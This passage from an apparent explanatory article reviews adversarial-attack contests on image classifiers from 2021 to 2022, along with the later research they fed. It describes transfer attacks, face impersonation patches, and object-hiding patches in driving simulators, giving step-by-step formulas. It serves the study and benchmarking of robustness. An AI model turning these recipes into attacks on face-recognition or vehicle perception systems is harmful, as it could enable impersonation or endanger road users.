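MSE is the mean squared difference between the pixels of the two images. The published attack takes steps that raise L, so λ and φ must be negative, because positive values would reward making the image look as different as possible. The team used the same perceptual measure as the machine score, so they could balance it against attack success during the attack rather than afterwards.

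The rest of the entry used the usual momentum, smoothing, random resizing and averaging of logits across several surrogate models, one of which was a vision transformer. The team also used a Sobel filter, which finds the edges in a picture, to make the changes less visible.

DemiguiseWoo did not publish a perturbation budget, but it took 45 steps of 0.36 and five of 0.072, so no colour value could move by more than 16.56.

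### Averaging the gradient over several copies

Advers, the fourth-placed team, started from a drawback of random resizing, which is that the single copy used at each step may point the wrong way. The team's method, Gradient Refining, computes the gradient for n copies at every step and averages them:

g = (1/n) · Σᵢ W ∗ ∇J(Tᵢ(x), y)

where Tᵢ is a random resizing and W is the smoothing kernel. If three copies give one colour value the gradient entries +0.4, −0.3 and +0.2, the average is +0.1 and the value rises. An attack that had drawn only the second copy would have lowered it.

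Wang, Yan and colleagues tested the idea in *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Gradient Refining* (2021), using a ResNet-101 surrogate, a budget of 16 and eight steps. The table gives the average success rate against three hidden classifiers, one of them adversarially trained.

| Attack | One copy per step | 11 copies per step |
|---|---|---|
| Resizing | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Resizing + smoothing | 60.2% | 69.3% |
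| Resizing + smoothing + momentum | 76.1% | 82.1% |

The extra copies did help, but the attack in the right-hand column uses 11 times as many gradients. Wang and colleagues did not compare it with an ordinary attack given the same amount of computation. Momentum also averages gradients, across steps instead of copies, and in the table, adding it to the one-copy attack helped more than the extra copies did.

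Advers nevertheless left momentum out of its contest entry, because the team found that momentum made the changes easier to see. The entry used nine copies at each of 40 steps, with a budget of 32 for every image. AML-CV's *Workshop on Adversarial Machine Learning in Real-World Computer Vision Systems* (2021), the programme of the event that hosted the contest, lists Gradient Refining among its posters.

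### Rotation

The fifth team, fangzheng00, resized and padded the image at each step and also rotated it by a random angle of up to 30 degrees in either direction, although Xie and colleagues had preferred resizing with padding to rotation. The team averaged eight surrogates, four with ordinary training and four with adversarial training, and kept every colour value within 16 of the original. It found that more steps improved transfer, but stopped at 100 because of limited time and hardware.

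### The sixth team's two changes to the step

The sixth team, green hand, had the same name as the winner of the white-box track and was probably the same group. *CVPR2021 Competition Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, by qilong-zhang, lists the team's methods, two of which change how the attack turns a gradient into a step.

**Patch-wise steps.** An ordinary iterative attack clips any change that exceeds the budget and discards the excess. The attack in *Patch-wise Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Network* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) takes larger steps and passes the excess on to neighbouring pixels. With a budget of 16 and ten steps, an ordinary step is 1.6, and an amplification factor of 2.5 raises it to 4. A colour value that rises at each of the first four steps reaches the budget, and a fifth step would exceed it by 4.

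The program adds up such excesses over a square around each pixel, then moves that pixel by a small extra amount, for instance 1, in the direction of the sum. This spreads the changes into patches instead of leaving them at scattered pixels. The paper's abstract reports improvements in success rate of 9.2% against defended models and 3.7% against normally trained ones. The larger gain against defended models fits the earlier finding that smooth perturbations help most against defences.

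The usual attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a colour value that hardly affects the loss moves as far as one that affects it strongly. Gao, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Staircase Sign Method for Boosting Adversarial Attacks* (2021) that this estimates the gradient poorly. Their method groups the entries by size and gives larger steps to the groups with larger entries.

Suppose an image has only two colour values, with gradient entries of 0.9 and −0.1. The sign step (1, −1) has a cosine similarity of 0.78 to the gradient. A staircase step of (1.5, −0.5) has the same average size and a cosine similarity of 0.98. Gao and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare step directions on the surrogate with the gradient of the target.

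According to qilong-zhang, replacing the sign step with the staircase step in an attack that used resizing and smoothing raised its score from about 8 to about 22 out of 100. This was one test of a one-line change, and the team gave no separate figures for success and image quality, so the source of the gain is unclear.

### How unrestricted the entries were

Four of the five best teams kept a limit on how far each colour value could move:

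| Team | Limit on each colour value |
|---|---|
| AdvRandom | 4 to 64, chosen for each image |
| GoodAdv | None |
| DemiguiseWoo | About 16.6, implied by its steps |
| Advers | 32 |
| fangzheng00 | 16 |

Green hand did not state a budget, but its 40 steps of about 0.6 add up to about 24, and its patch-wise method is built around a fixed limit. Most of the successful entries thus closely resembled the attacks in CAAD, even though the contest was called unrestricted. The organisers had hoped for large, visible and natural-looking changes, such as altered colours or textures.

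One reason is that teams needed a high enough machine score to reach the final. Advers reported trying many kinds of attack in the first stage and choosing bounded pixel changes because they scored higher.

Another reason is that the unrestricted attacks of the time transferred badly. In tests by Liu and colleagues, an attack that shifts an image's colours fooled the models it was computed on 89.7% of the time, but a hidden Inception ResNet V2 only 9.1% of the time. The rates for an attack that changes texture and style were 54.2% and 12.4%. Contestants, who could not see the target models, had good reason to stay with methods that transferred.

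### Recomputing the results

The organisers published these results for the top five:

| Team | Stage 1 success | Stage 1 score | Stage 2 success | Stage 2 score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRandom | 86.96% | 81.98 | 82.76% | 74.93 | 2,210 |
| GoodAdv | 46.08% | 42.40 | 76.04% | 57.32 | 2,114 |
| DemiguiseWoo | 92.78% | 84.69 | 76.60% | 63.31 | 1,861 |
| Advers | 95.14% | 87.80 | 80.00% | 66.27 | 1,816 |
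| fangzheng00 | 78.26% | 71.17 | 80.00% | 56.37 | 1,805 |

GoodAdv reported its own total as 10,567.8, Advers as 9,081.6 and fangzheng00 as 9,026.2. Each total is five times the organisers' figure, so these are evidently the scores before the division by 5.

Dividing each team's total by the number of images that fooled the target gives its average quality mark. Advers had a total of 9,081.6 and fooled the target on 4,774 of the 5,000 images (95.48%), for an average of 1.90. fangzheng00, with a success rate of 78.38%, averaged 2.30. The winners published their own average, 2.85, which implies a success rate of 77.5%. Images that had lost their meaning count as zero in these averages, so the marks for the remaining images may have been higher.

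| Team | Stage 2 score as a share of success | Success in the final | Average quality, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRandom | 0.91 | 77.5% | 2.85 |
| GoodAdv | 0.75 | About 92% or more | 2.30 or less |
| DemiguiseWoo | 0.83 | About 81% or more | 2.30 or less |
| Advers | 0.83 | 95.5% | 1.90 |
| fangzheng00 | 0.70 | 78.4% | 2.30 |

The upper limits for GoodAdv and DemiguiseWoo follow from the winners' statement that their average quality was 23.91% above that of the "runner-up", which had 2.3. If "runner-up" means the team with the second-best quality in the final, no team other than the winners scored above 2.3. If it means the second-placed team, GoodAdv scored exactly 2.3 and the statement sets no limit for DemiguiseWoo.

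Under either reading, the organisers' explanation of GoodAdv's second place is doubtful. Chen and colleagues wrote that it placed so high despite low success rates because most of its images had good visual quality. But with an average mark of at most 2.30, it must have fooled the target on about 92% of images to reach 2,114. The organisers may have been thinking of its second-stage success rate of 76%. At that rate, its average mark would have been 2.78, nearly equal to the winner's.

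GoodAdv therefore had a higher success rate than fangzheng00, but its images were no better. It beat Advers on quality, since its average quality score cannot have been below 2.11 even if every image fooled the target. Neither GoodAdv nor the organisers explained how a method that fooled 46% of images in the first stage reached 92% in the final.

The claim about quality fits the winner, AdvRandom, much better. It fooled the target on nearly the same share of images as fangzheng00, but its average mark was 24% higher. With a quality of 2.30, it would have scored about 1,780 and finished behind fangzheng00. The two entries used different surrogates, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the budget, but it is the closest thing to a test of that choice under human judges.

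An average mark of 2.85 is slightly below the middle level of the quality scale, which the organisers described as "so so". Even the best entry probably left many images visibly damaged.

The machine measures did not predict human opinion well. Dividing each team's second-stage score by its success rate leaves only the FID and LPIPS terms, and on these fangzheng00 did worst of the five teams. But people gave its images a higher average mark than those of Advers, which had done much better on FID and LPIPS. The teams may have changed their settings between stages, so this is not a controlled comparison.

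### About one hundred teams or 1,559

Chen and colleagues wrote that they evaluated 3,007 submissions from "around one hundred teams". The winners said they beat 1,559 teams, and Wang and colleagues gave the number as 1,558. Tianchi required teams to register before downloading the photographs, so the larger figures probably count registrations and the smaller one the teams that submitted something. One hundred teams would have averaged about 30 submissions each, which is plausible over ten weeks, while 1,559 teams would have averaged fewer than two.

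The distinction affects how impressive the rankings are. The winner beat about a hundred working entries, not more than 1,500.

### Minimum changes after the contest

Liu and colleagues turned the winning entry into a general method, which they call a geometry-aware framework. "Geometry" refers to the distance between an image and the boundary where the classifier's label changes. An image near the boundary needs a smaller perturbation budget than one far from it.

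The method was tested on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with Inception ResNet V2 as the hidden target. A successful image earned 1/ε points, where ε was the limit on how much the image could be altered, so an image with a limit of 4 earned four times as many points as one with a limit of 16. The score was the average over all images.

| Attack | Success rate | Average reward when successful | Score |
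|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum, resizing and smoothing, fixed budget | 63.9% | 0.1147 | 7.33% |
| The same, with a budget for each image | 69.4% | 0.1358 | 9.42% |

The adaptive version did better on both counts, but the researchers chose the validation threshold by trying several values against the test model and keeping the best. A contestant could not have done this freely, so the figures somewhat overstate performance against an unknown target.

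The method depends on how the attacker divides the available models into training and validation groups. If both groups contained the same models, the validation models would be fooled almost at once, and every image would get a budget that was too small. Liu and colleagues devised a measure for choosing a division without querying the target. It simplifies to

ℓ = A + B + 2C

where A is the average rate at which attacks transfer between models in the training group, B is the same for the validation group, and C is the rate from the training group to the validation group. A low value means that the models in each group differ from one another and that the two groups differ too. Across many divisions, the measure had an average correlation of about −0.82 with the score, so a lower ℓ went with better attacks.

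In three divisions examined more closely, the adaptive budget raised the score by 28% to 34%. This advantage was fairly steady, but the division mattered about as much. With adaptive budgets, the best division scored 11.6% and the worst 8.23%.

### Changing style instead of pixels

The same paper contains a truly unrestricted attack. It uses an encoder φ, which converts a photograph into feature maps, and a decoder, which converts them back. For each map, the program calculates the mean μ and the spread around it, which together describe style, such as colour and texture. It then rescales both:

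φ̃ = e^(τ₁) · (φ(x) − μ) + e^(τ₂) · μ

Suppose a map has the values 1 and 3, so its mean is 2. If the attack multiplies the spread by 1.5 and the mean by 1.2, the values become 0.9 and 3.9. The arrangement of high and low values, which carries the content of the picture, stays the same. The attack searches for multipliers that fool the training models. It again uses momentum, random resizing and a budget for each image, but here the budget limits the multipliers.

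This version fooled the hidden Inception ResNet V2 on 58.3% of images, compared with 12.4% for the original style attack. It was also much more effective than pixel changes against adversarially trained models. For example, the feature-denoising ResNeXt-101 from CAAD's 2018 defence winners labelled 80.3% of the unaltered photographs correctly, 78.7% after the transferred pixel attack and 47.8% after the transferred style attack. A white-box PGD attack with a budget of 4 reduced its accuracy to 52.2%.

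The network's adversarial training had not covered changes in style. Normally trained networks did not show this pattern. A large EfficientNet kept 86.0% accuracy under the style attack and 81.3% under the pixel attack.

The contest's annotators judged only the pixel version, so the claim that the style attack preserves meaning has not been tested in the way the contest tested its entries.

### Generative attacks and what people notice

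Later attackers extended the idea of changing an internal description of the image. Many now use diffusion models, the networks behind most image generators, which produce a picture by removing noise step by step. The attacker converts a photograph into a latent, the model's compressed description of it, alters the latent, and uses the model to turn it back into a picture. A small change to the latent can alter lighting, material or texture coherently, which a small change to each pixel cannot.

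*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) describes several attacks of this kind from 2023 to 2025. Some of them limit how far the latent may move, which brings back a fixed budget, but in latent space. The paper still classes them as unrestricted because they set no limit on the resulting pixel changes.

They also put the human side of the contest on a firmer footing. In their definition, an unrestricted adversarial example must keep its meaning, fool the model, and look no more modified than an original. The last condition is

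|E[R(x′)] − E[R(x)]| ≤ Δ

where R is a person's rating of how modified an image looks, E is the average, and Δ is a tolerance, which they set at 0.2. The comparison is with ordinary photographs from the same source, not with an ideal picture. ImageNet photographs are often old and badly lit, and an altered image may share those faults without looking suspicious.

Fazlija and colleagues tested six attacks, three that changed colours and three that used diffusion models. They recruited 346 participants, screened for colour blindness and for understanding the task. None of the attacks produced images that passed as unmodified. OpenAI's GPT-4o, tried as a low-cost first screen, consistently flagged the altered images from four of the six attacks.

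This result sets a stricter standard than the contest did, because Alibaba's annotators could give an image a good mark even if they noticed a change, as long as the object was clear. The contest report mentions no checks on the annotators' colour vision or attention, and no estimate of how much their marks varied. According to Fazlija and colleagues, earlier papers with human raters, including the winners' own, offer no statistically significant evidence on the point. They also note that many papers rely only on automatic measures that predict human perception poorly, which is consistent with the mismatch between the contest's machine scores and its human marks.

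Generative attacks have not replaced the older approach. Shu, Tu and Liu (2025) still compute a transfer attack on Inception V3 by averaging the gradients of several transformed images, as Advers did. They divide each image into a sensitive region around the object and a less sensitive background. They randomly rescale blocks and resample colours in the sensitive region, and randomly mask frequencies in the background.

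GoodAdv had changed frequencies to create the adversarial image itself, whereas Shu and colleagues change them only to vary the surrogate model's input. Their attack's average success rate was 10.4 points higher than that of an earlier frequency-based method and 3.4 points higher than that of an attack that varies the colour channels.

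## Contests on training data, faces and driving, 2021 to 2022

In the contests up to CVPR 2021, entrants submitted altered images, attack programs or classifiers. For the eighth phase of the Security AI Challenger Program, Alibaba and Tsinghua asked for a training set instead. At the end of 2022, other hosts held contests on forged videos, face matching and driving, where attackers often cover only part of a scene with a patch.

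### A contest over the training set

The eighth phase accompanied a workshop on 28 February 2022 at AAAI 2022, an artificial intelligence conference. The organisers borrowed the idea from a contest launched by the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng, in which the model stayed fixed and entrants improved the data.

Under the rules in AdvML Workshop's *Workshop at AAAI 2022*, an entry could contain up to 50,000 images, the size of the usual CIFAR-10 training set, with a label vector for each. A label vector can hold a probability for every class, so an entrant could label a blurred picture 0.8 cat and 0.2 dog. Entrants also chose training settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. If two entries scored the same, the one with fewer images won.

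| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants | 3,691 | 50 |
| Networks to train | ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 | WideResNet, PreActResNet-18 |
| Open to change | Images, labels, training settings | Training settings only |
| Score of unaltered CIFAR-10 | 75.23 | 63.31 |

The organisers replaced the networks and the secret test images for the second stage, but the dataset stayed the same. An entrant who had tuned the data to ResNet-50 would therefore fall behind.

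### How the entrants built their data

The winners, Zihao Wang and Zhengwei Fang, competed as Kanra, and were probably the same group as the team of that name that came fifth in the white-box contest at CVPR 2021. The code they released in *Data-Centric Robust Learning on ML Models* runs three programs in turn. The first corrupts images, the second makes adversarial examples against a downloaded "teacher" network, and the third merges the results. The code requires the RobustBench and AutoAttack software, so the teacher was probably one of the adversarially trained networks in the RobustBench ranking.

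Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting the Potential of Datasets*, explain their entry in more detail. The team, from the Harbin Institute of Technology, came third in the first stage with 98.96 and fourth in the second with 85.19. It started from 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and replaced every one of them:

1. It turned a fifth of the images into adversarial examples, using 300 steps of an attack with momentum, gradient smoothing, random resizing and the logit loss of Zhao and colleagues. Here the attack lowered the true label's logit. The surrogates were five common networks, whose logits the program averaged.
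2. It ran that attack twice per image. One run allowed each colour value to change by up to 8. The other limited the square root of the sum of all squared changes to 1.0, with colours on a scale from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, that allows a change of about 4.6 on the usual scale. The program added the two perturbations together.
3. It gave each remaining image one of 14 corruptions at random, such as rain, snow, frost or elastic distortion. That works out at about 2,860 images per corruption.

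*Towards Efficient Data-Centric Robust Machine Learning with Noise-based Augmentation* (2022) describes the eighth-placed entry, which used less computationally demanding methods. Its developers compared several kinds of noise and chose Gaussian noise, which shifts every colour value by a small random amount; salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels white or black; and PGD perturbations. They reported a final score 20.03% above the baseline.

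All three entries combined ordinary corruptions with adversarial examples. Adversarial training generates new attacks as the network changes, but a dataset can contain only attacks computed beforehand against other networks. These attacks are of little use in training unless they transfer to the network being trained, so Zhong and colleagues used methods from the attack contests.

### What the scores measured

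After the contest, the organisers released the secret test images. Zhong and colleagues trained six networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 and on their own data, and tested them on the second-stage images. The table shows the accuracy of four of these networks with each training set.

| Network | Unaltered images | Adversarial images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 98.64% → 92.75% | 32.73% → 60.52% | 55.12% → 83.36% |
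| WideResNet | 99.28% → 96.30% | 34.28% → 62.42% | 61.32% → 89.58% |
| PreActResNet-18 | 98.66% → 93.30% | 33.75% → 58.34% | 62.78% → 83.93% |
| MobileNetV2 | 90.91% → 84.74% | 43.25% → 46.99% | 56.67% → 72.58% |

The team wrote that accuracy on adversarial and corrupted images rose by more than 20 points. But MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, gained less than four points on adversarial images, although it was one of the five surrogates. PreActResNet-18, which was not a surrogate, gained nearly 25.

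Zhong and colleagues define the score as the average of the accuracies on unaltered, adversarial and corrupted images, so each kind counts for a third. By that definition, their measurements would give the two second-stage networks an average of 80.6, well below the team's score of 85.19. The organisers describe a plain classification rate, in which every image counts equally. Unaltered images made up 4.55% of the second test. If adversarial images made up about 7% and corrupted images the rest, the measurements give 85.19.

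This estimate is rough, because the team may have trained its networks somewhat differently for the paper. Estimating from the baseline score gives an even smaller share of adversarial images, about 1.5%. If either figure is right, the second stage mostly tested resistance to noise, blur and weather. That would also explain why a mix of four corrupted images to every adversarial one, with no unaltered images, worked best in the contest.

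CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images, of which 10,000 form the public test set. Zhong and colleagues started with all 60,000 and removed 10,000 at random to get under the size limit, so their training data included about five sixths of the public test images. The organisers had warned that some of the first-stage test would come from the public test set, and they advised against training on it but did not forbid it.

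The first-stage score of 98.96, on a test that included attacks and corruptions, was therefore probably due in part to memorised test images. The overlap may have continued in the second stage. Networks like these usually label about 95% of unseen CIFAR-10 images correctly, but three of the four in the table reached about 99% before the change of data. A network that had memorised five sixths of the test images would also reach about 99%. It is unclear whether other leading teams did the same.

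The organisers made the adversarial test images in advance, so no attacker adapted to the trained networks. The contest did not measure how the networks would cope with a white-box attacker, who could compute new perturbations against any of them. Zhong and colleagues wrote that their gains did not match those of the best methods that change the model or its training.

The limit of 50,000 images also held the method back, because each adversarial example took the place of another image. The winners of a 2025 contest at the ECML-PKDD conference, who described their entry in *Colliding with Adversaries at ECML-PKDD 2025 Model Robustness Competition 1st Prize Solution* (2025), did not have this problem. They adapted the organisers' attack so that it no longer queried a model, made 50 variants of each sample and kept the correct labels.

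A contest at CVPR 2022 also aimed to make models resistant to noise. On the Chinese code-sharing platform OpenI, *CVPR 2022 Art of Robustness Workshop Model Defense Challenge* gives the goal as building "robust models against noises". CVF's *The Art of Robustness* (2022) records the workshop that hosted the contest, and the ArtofRobust Workshop programme set aside 20 minutes for the challenges on 19 June.

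### The Artificial Intelligence Security Competition

The contest at the end of 2022 had more official backing. According to Dong and colleagues, its hosts were Zhongguancun Laboratory; the China Industrial Control Systems Cyber Emergency Response Team, a state centre for industrial security; Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence; and the company RealAI. Yinpeng Dong, who had helped organise the 2021 white-box contest, was again first author of the report.

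| Track | Material | Networks | Leading approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | A purpose-made set, plus five academic collections including FaceForensics++ and ForgeryNet | EfficientNet-B4, ResNeSt | Training in stages on partly labelled data |
| Driving | Videos from the simulator CARLA | YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN | Patches that fool object detectors |
| Faces | LFW, a public collection of face photographs | ArcFace, CosFace, MobileFaceNet and others | Patches that fool face matchers |

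Only the driving and face tracks required attacks like those in the earlier contests. Entrants in the deepfake track analysed forged faces to identify which method produced a forgery (attribution) and to spot anomalies.

Attribution is limited by a shortage of labels, because new forgery methods appear faster than anyone can label their output. According to Dong and colleagues, the leading teams used pseudo-labels. The developer trains a network on the labelled videos, runs it on the unlabelled ones, adds those it classifies more confidently to the training set with its answers as labels, and trains it again. For example, if the network gives one unlabelled video a 0.97 probability of coming from method B and another a probability of 0.55, the first joins the training set as "B" and the second waits for a later round, when the network may be more confident. The risk is that a confident mistake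 also enters the training set and the next round reinforces it.

The Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences ran two deepfake contests. *DFGC 2021* (Peng, Fan and colleagues, 2021) describes the first as a "game" between forgers and detectors, much as CAAD had matched attacks with defences. The winners came from universities in Shenzhen, Wuhan, Guangzhou and Hefei and from the speech technology company iFlytek. *DFGC 2022* (Peng, Xiang and colleagues, 2022), the report on the second contest, says that face swaps were becoming harder to detect even as detection improved.

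### A patch on a face

A patch attack reverses the bargain of the earlier contests. The attacker may change only a small area, such as a strip across the eyes, but may change it completely. As in the Security AI Challenger Program's earlier face contest, an impersonator wants the altered photograph's embedding to be close to the victim's. The basic attack goes as follows:

1. Choose a mask M that is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere.
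2. Put a patch p on the attacker's photograph x:

   x′ = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ p

3. Compute the average similarity to the victim's photograph v over K surrogate face networks:

   L(p) = (1/K) · Σₖ cos(fₖ(x′), fₖ(v))

   where fₖ gives the embedding and cos is the cosine similarity.
4. Step along the gradient and keep the colours printable:

   p ← Clip(p + α · sign(∇ₚL))

5. Repeat until the similarity is comfortably above the matcher's threshold.

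Clip here only keeps values between 0 and 255. With that much freedom, a patch can easily overfit to the surrogates. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition*, one of whose authors worked on it as an intern at RealAI, proposes a remedy. The attacker takes a generative model G that has learned to draw human faces and sets p = G(w), where w is the short list of numbers from which the model draws. Step 4 then changes w instead of the pixels:

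w ← w + α · ∇_wL

Every patch the attack can now reach looks like part of a face. The researchers found that face-like patches made the surrogates and the target respond much more alike. A plausible reason is that any competent face network must respond to eyes and noses, whereas its response to odd textures depends on the particulars of its training. As an invented example, suppose a patch of free pixels raises the similarity to 0.9 on the surrogates but only to 0.2 on the hidden target, while a face-like patch reaches 0.6 and 0.45. With a threshold of 0.4, only the face-like patch would fool the target.

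A printed patch also has to work when it appears larger or smaller, tilted, or slightly out of place in the camera image. In *EAP*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024) designed a patch that can be printed on a small portable printer and stuck to any part of the face. Their method applies random similarity transformations (rotating, scaling and shifting) during the attack, works at several image resolutions, and finds gradient features that several face networks share. Random resizing and ensembles of surrogate models had served the same purpose in CAAD, where the attacks were entirely digital.

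Impersonation with patches remains difficult. According to *SAP-DIFF* (2025), existing methods assume a very capable attacker, succeed too rarely and need too many queries.

LFW consists of photograph files, so a patch in the contest could succeed without passing in front of a camera. Many face recognition systems also check for spoofing by testing whether a live person is present. At a gate with such a system, someone wearing a printed patch has to fool both the matcher and the spoofing check, but a score on LFW covers only the matcher. The Institute of Automation has run contests on detecting spoofing since 2019. *Unified Physical-Digital Attack Detection Challenge* (2024) reports that the institute's 2021 contest, on realistic three-dimensional masks, attracted 195 teams.

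### A patch in a driving simulator

In the driving track, the attacker needed one patch to work across a whole video. The general method resembles the face attack, with an extra step for the movement of the car:

1. Record the scene in the simulator from many distances and angles. For each frame i, note where the surface that will carry the patch appears.
2. For each frame, compute Aᵢ(p), the patch as the camera would see it, shrunk and tilted to fit the surface, and paste it in.
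3. Run the detector and find every candidate box b on the object. To hide the object, minimise the boxes' confidence scores c, averaged over N frames:

   L(p) = (1/N) · Σᵢ Σ_b c_b(xᵢ with Aᵢ(p) pasted in)

4. Update p against the gradient. Shrinking and tilting only take weighted averages of the patch's pixels, so the gradient passes back through them.
5. Place the finished patch in a part of the simulated world that the attack has not used, and count the frames in which the detector fails.

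A camera captures less of a patch's fine detail from farther away. An object W metres wide at a distance of d metres covers about F · W/d pixels, where F depends on the lens. With F = 800, a patch one metre wide covers 80 pixels at 10 metres and 20 pixels at 40 metres. If the patch is a grid of 80 by 80 dots, each camera pixel at 40 metres averages 16 of them. Alternating black and white dots blur to grey, but a black area ten dots wide still shows. The attack therefore needs coarse patterns, for much the same reason that smooth perturbations got past the denoising defences of 2017.

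*Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) shows step 5 in practice. The study made patches and car textures in one CARLA town and tested them in another, for instance training in Town06 and testing in Town04. Without an attack, YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 both scored above 99% on average precision, a measure that rewards finding every object and raising few false alarms. Random patches also caused some wrong detections. A contest that counts failures without comparing them with those caused by random patches would credit attackers with errors that any bright sticker could cause.

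### From the simulator to the road

The same researchers first had to retrain both detectors on CARLA images because the public versions did badly on them. Simulated cars and roads evidently look different enough from real ones to confuse a detector trained on photographs. A patch that fools a detector retrained on simulated images may therefore not work as well against one in a real car.

An attack can also work less well on fabric than in a digital image even when the detector stays the same. *SecureNN Design of Secured Autonomous Cyber Physical Systems* reports results for a T-shirt with a printed pattern that hides its wearer from the detector YOLOv2. The designers modelled how the cloth deforms as the person moves. The attack succeeded 74% of the time on digital images and 57% in the physical world.

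A physical patch that fools a detector may still not make a car do anything dangerous, because driving software usually tracks an object over time and does not drop it after one missed frame. If a tracker drops a car after five misses in a row, and a patch hides the car in 80% of frames, the chance of missing it in a particular run of five is 0.8⁵, or 33%, assuming the misses are independent. If the patch hides the car in 57% of frames, the chance is 6%. Real misses cluster at certain distances and angles, so the true chance could be much higher, and a long drive offers many runs of five. The success rate per frame is therefore not enough to show whether a patch is dangerous. *On the System-Level Effectiveness of Physical Object-Hiding Adversarial Attack in Autonomous Driving* (2022) criticised all earlier physical work on hiding objects for testing only the detector and not the rest of the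 driving system.

Another series of contests did judge how the vehicle behaved. Baidu Security, part of the Chinese search company, hosted the first AutoDriving CTF, a "capture the flag" contest on self-driving cars, on 26 September 2020. According to *ICS Team Takes 1st Place at Baidu’s AutoDriving Capture the Flag Competition* (2020), published by the University of California, Irvine, 24 teams took part and the university's team won.

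The 2021 edition ran alongside the DEF CON hacker convention and drew more than 100 teams, according to its organisers in *SoK* (2022). The tasks included spoofing GPS and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) and attacking lane detection. The plan on the DEF CON forum was to score attacks by their effect, such as whether the car moved into the wrong lane, and to have entrants also investigate incidents, detect false sensor data and create dangerous traffic patterns.

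Most of these tasks also ran in simulators, with only a few planned for real vehicles. When the organisers asked the five winning teams about the simulation software, all five said it was helpful, but two wanted an online version because it needed so much computing power.

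## How later research reused and retested the contest methods

While contest hosts turned to driving simulators, researchers kept using the attacks and defences from the image contests. They refer to three of the attacks by initials. MI (momentum iterative) is TSAIL's momentum attack, DI (diverse inputs) randomly resizes and pads the image, and TI (translation-invariant) attacks shifted copies of the image, a step usually computed by smoothing the gradient.

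### From contest entry to standard test

Some entrants published their own methods. Kurakin and colleagues' report on the NIPS 2017 contest has 23 authors, of whom three worked at Google Brain and most of the others came from the leading teams. The winner of the 2021 white-box track also developed its entry into a published method, Adaptive Auto Attack.

Released code let teams reuse methods from earlier contests. For example, Sharma and colleagues built their targeted CAAD entry on TSAIL's published 2017 attack.

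The practice images remained in use after the contests ended. CAAD's organisers supplied 1,000 "ImageNet-compatible" images, according to Dong, Zhang and Yu's account of the USTC entries. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than 100 attacks on what is evidently the same set, or its 2017 original. They cite the 2012 paper on the neural network AlexNet as the source, so their readers would not learn that the set came from a contest.

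Researchers also test new attacks on the contests' defended models. *A Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Method for Probabilistic Adversarial Attack and Learning* (2020) tests a white-box attack on the feature-denoising networks from CAAD's 2018 defence winners. *Structure Invariant Transformation for better Adversarial Transferability* (2023) tests its attack on the top three defences from the NIPS 2017 contest and labels the third "NIPS-r3", after its rank.

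Toolkits now bundle the attacks. Wang, Ge and colleagues released theirs as TransferAttack, with MI, DI and TI among its methods.

### Where the methods began

The contests in China spread MI, DI and TI but did not originate them.

| Method | First contest use | Conference paper | Part played by contests in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum (MI) | TSAIL, NIPS 2017 | CVPR 2018 | Spread it |
| Random resizing (DI) | Xie's team, NIPS 2017, as a defence | CVPR 2019 | Spread it and tested it on targeted attacks |
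| Gradient smoothing (TI) | NIPS 2017 entrants | CVPR 2019 | Spread it and tested it on targeted attacks |
| Feature denoising | FAIR & JHU, CAAD 2018 | CVPR 2019 | Gave it its first contest test |
| A budget for each image, set with validation models | AdvRandom, CVPR 2021 | 2022 | Origin |
| Biased restarts that abandon hopeless images | green hand, CVPR 2021 | 2022 | Origin |

The report describing MI came out in April 2018, a month before CAAD opened. Xie's paper on DI came out the same year, and the CAAD winners tested the method in time for their entry. But the smoothing used in TI had helped win CAAD's targeted track before TSAIL published its derivation in April 2019.

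The last two methods also drew on earlier work, such as output-diversified initialisation, but the teams put them together for the contests.

### Nesterov and scale-invariant attacks

Researchers usually claim that their newer attacks beat MI, DI and TI. Jiadong Lin and colleagues presented two of the earliest of these attacks at the ICLR 2020 conference.

The Nesterov attack (NI) changes where the program computes the gradient in the momentum attack:

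gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇J(xₜ + α · μ · gₜ, y) / ‖∇J(xₜ + α · μ · gₜ, y)‖₁

The momentum attack computes the gradient at the current image xₜ. NI first moves the image in the direction of the accumulated gradient, then computes the gradient there. If momentum is about to overshoot, the new gradient can correct it one step earlier.

Taken literally, the formula would barely change the image. The absolute entries of each normalised gradient add up to one, so after ten steps the running sum has an average magnitude of at most 10/268,203 per colour value on a 299×299 image. With α = 1.6, the look-ahead would shift the average value by less than a ten-thousandth of a colour level. Working code presumably divides by the average absolute entry instead of the total, which makes the look-ahead about as large as an ordinary step.

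The scale-invariant attack (SI) averages the gradient over several copies of the image, each with its colour values multiplied by a different constant, such as 1, 1/2 or 1/4. A classifier usually still recognises a darkened image, so each copy works somewhat like an extra surrogate. Each copy requires one more gradient computation.

### Equal numbers of copies

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, tested 23 attacks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with a perturbation budget of 16/255. They objected that newer attacks were reported to beat the DI and TI attacks in comparisons where the newer attacks averaged gradients over many copies of an image and DI and TI used only one.

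The comparison between variance tuning (VT), which averages gradients at random points near the image, and diverse inputs (DI) depended on how many copies each used. With Inception V3 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the target, VT with 20 copies succeeded on 68.62% of images, against 65.38% for DI with one copy. When DI also had 20 copies, it reached 76.46%.

The next table gives success rates for attacks computed on ResNet-50. The last column is LPIPS, the measure of visible change that the 2021 unrestricted contest used. The Admix attack blends in a faint image from another class.

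| Attack | DenseNet-121 | Inception V3 | Vision transformer | LPIPS (lower is better) |
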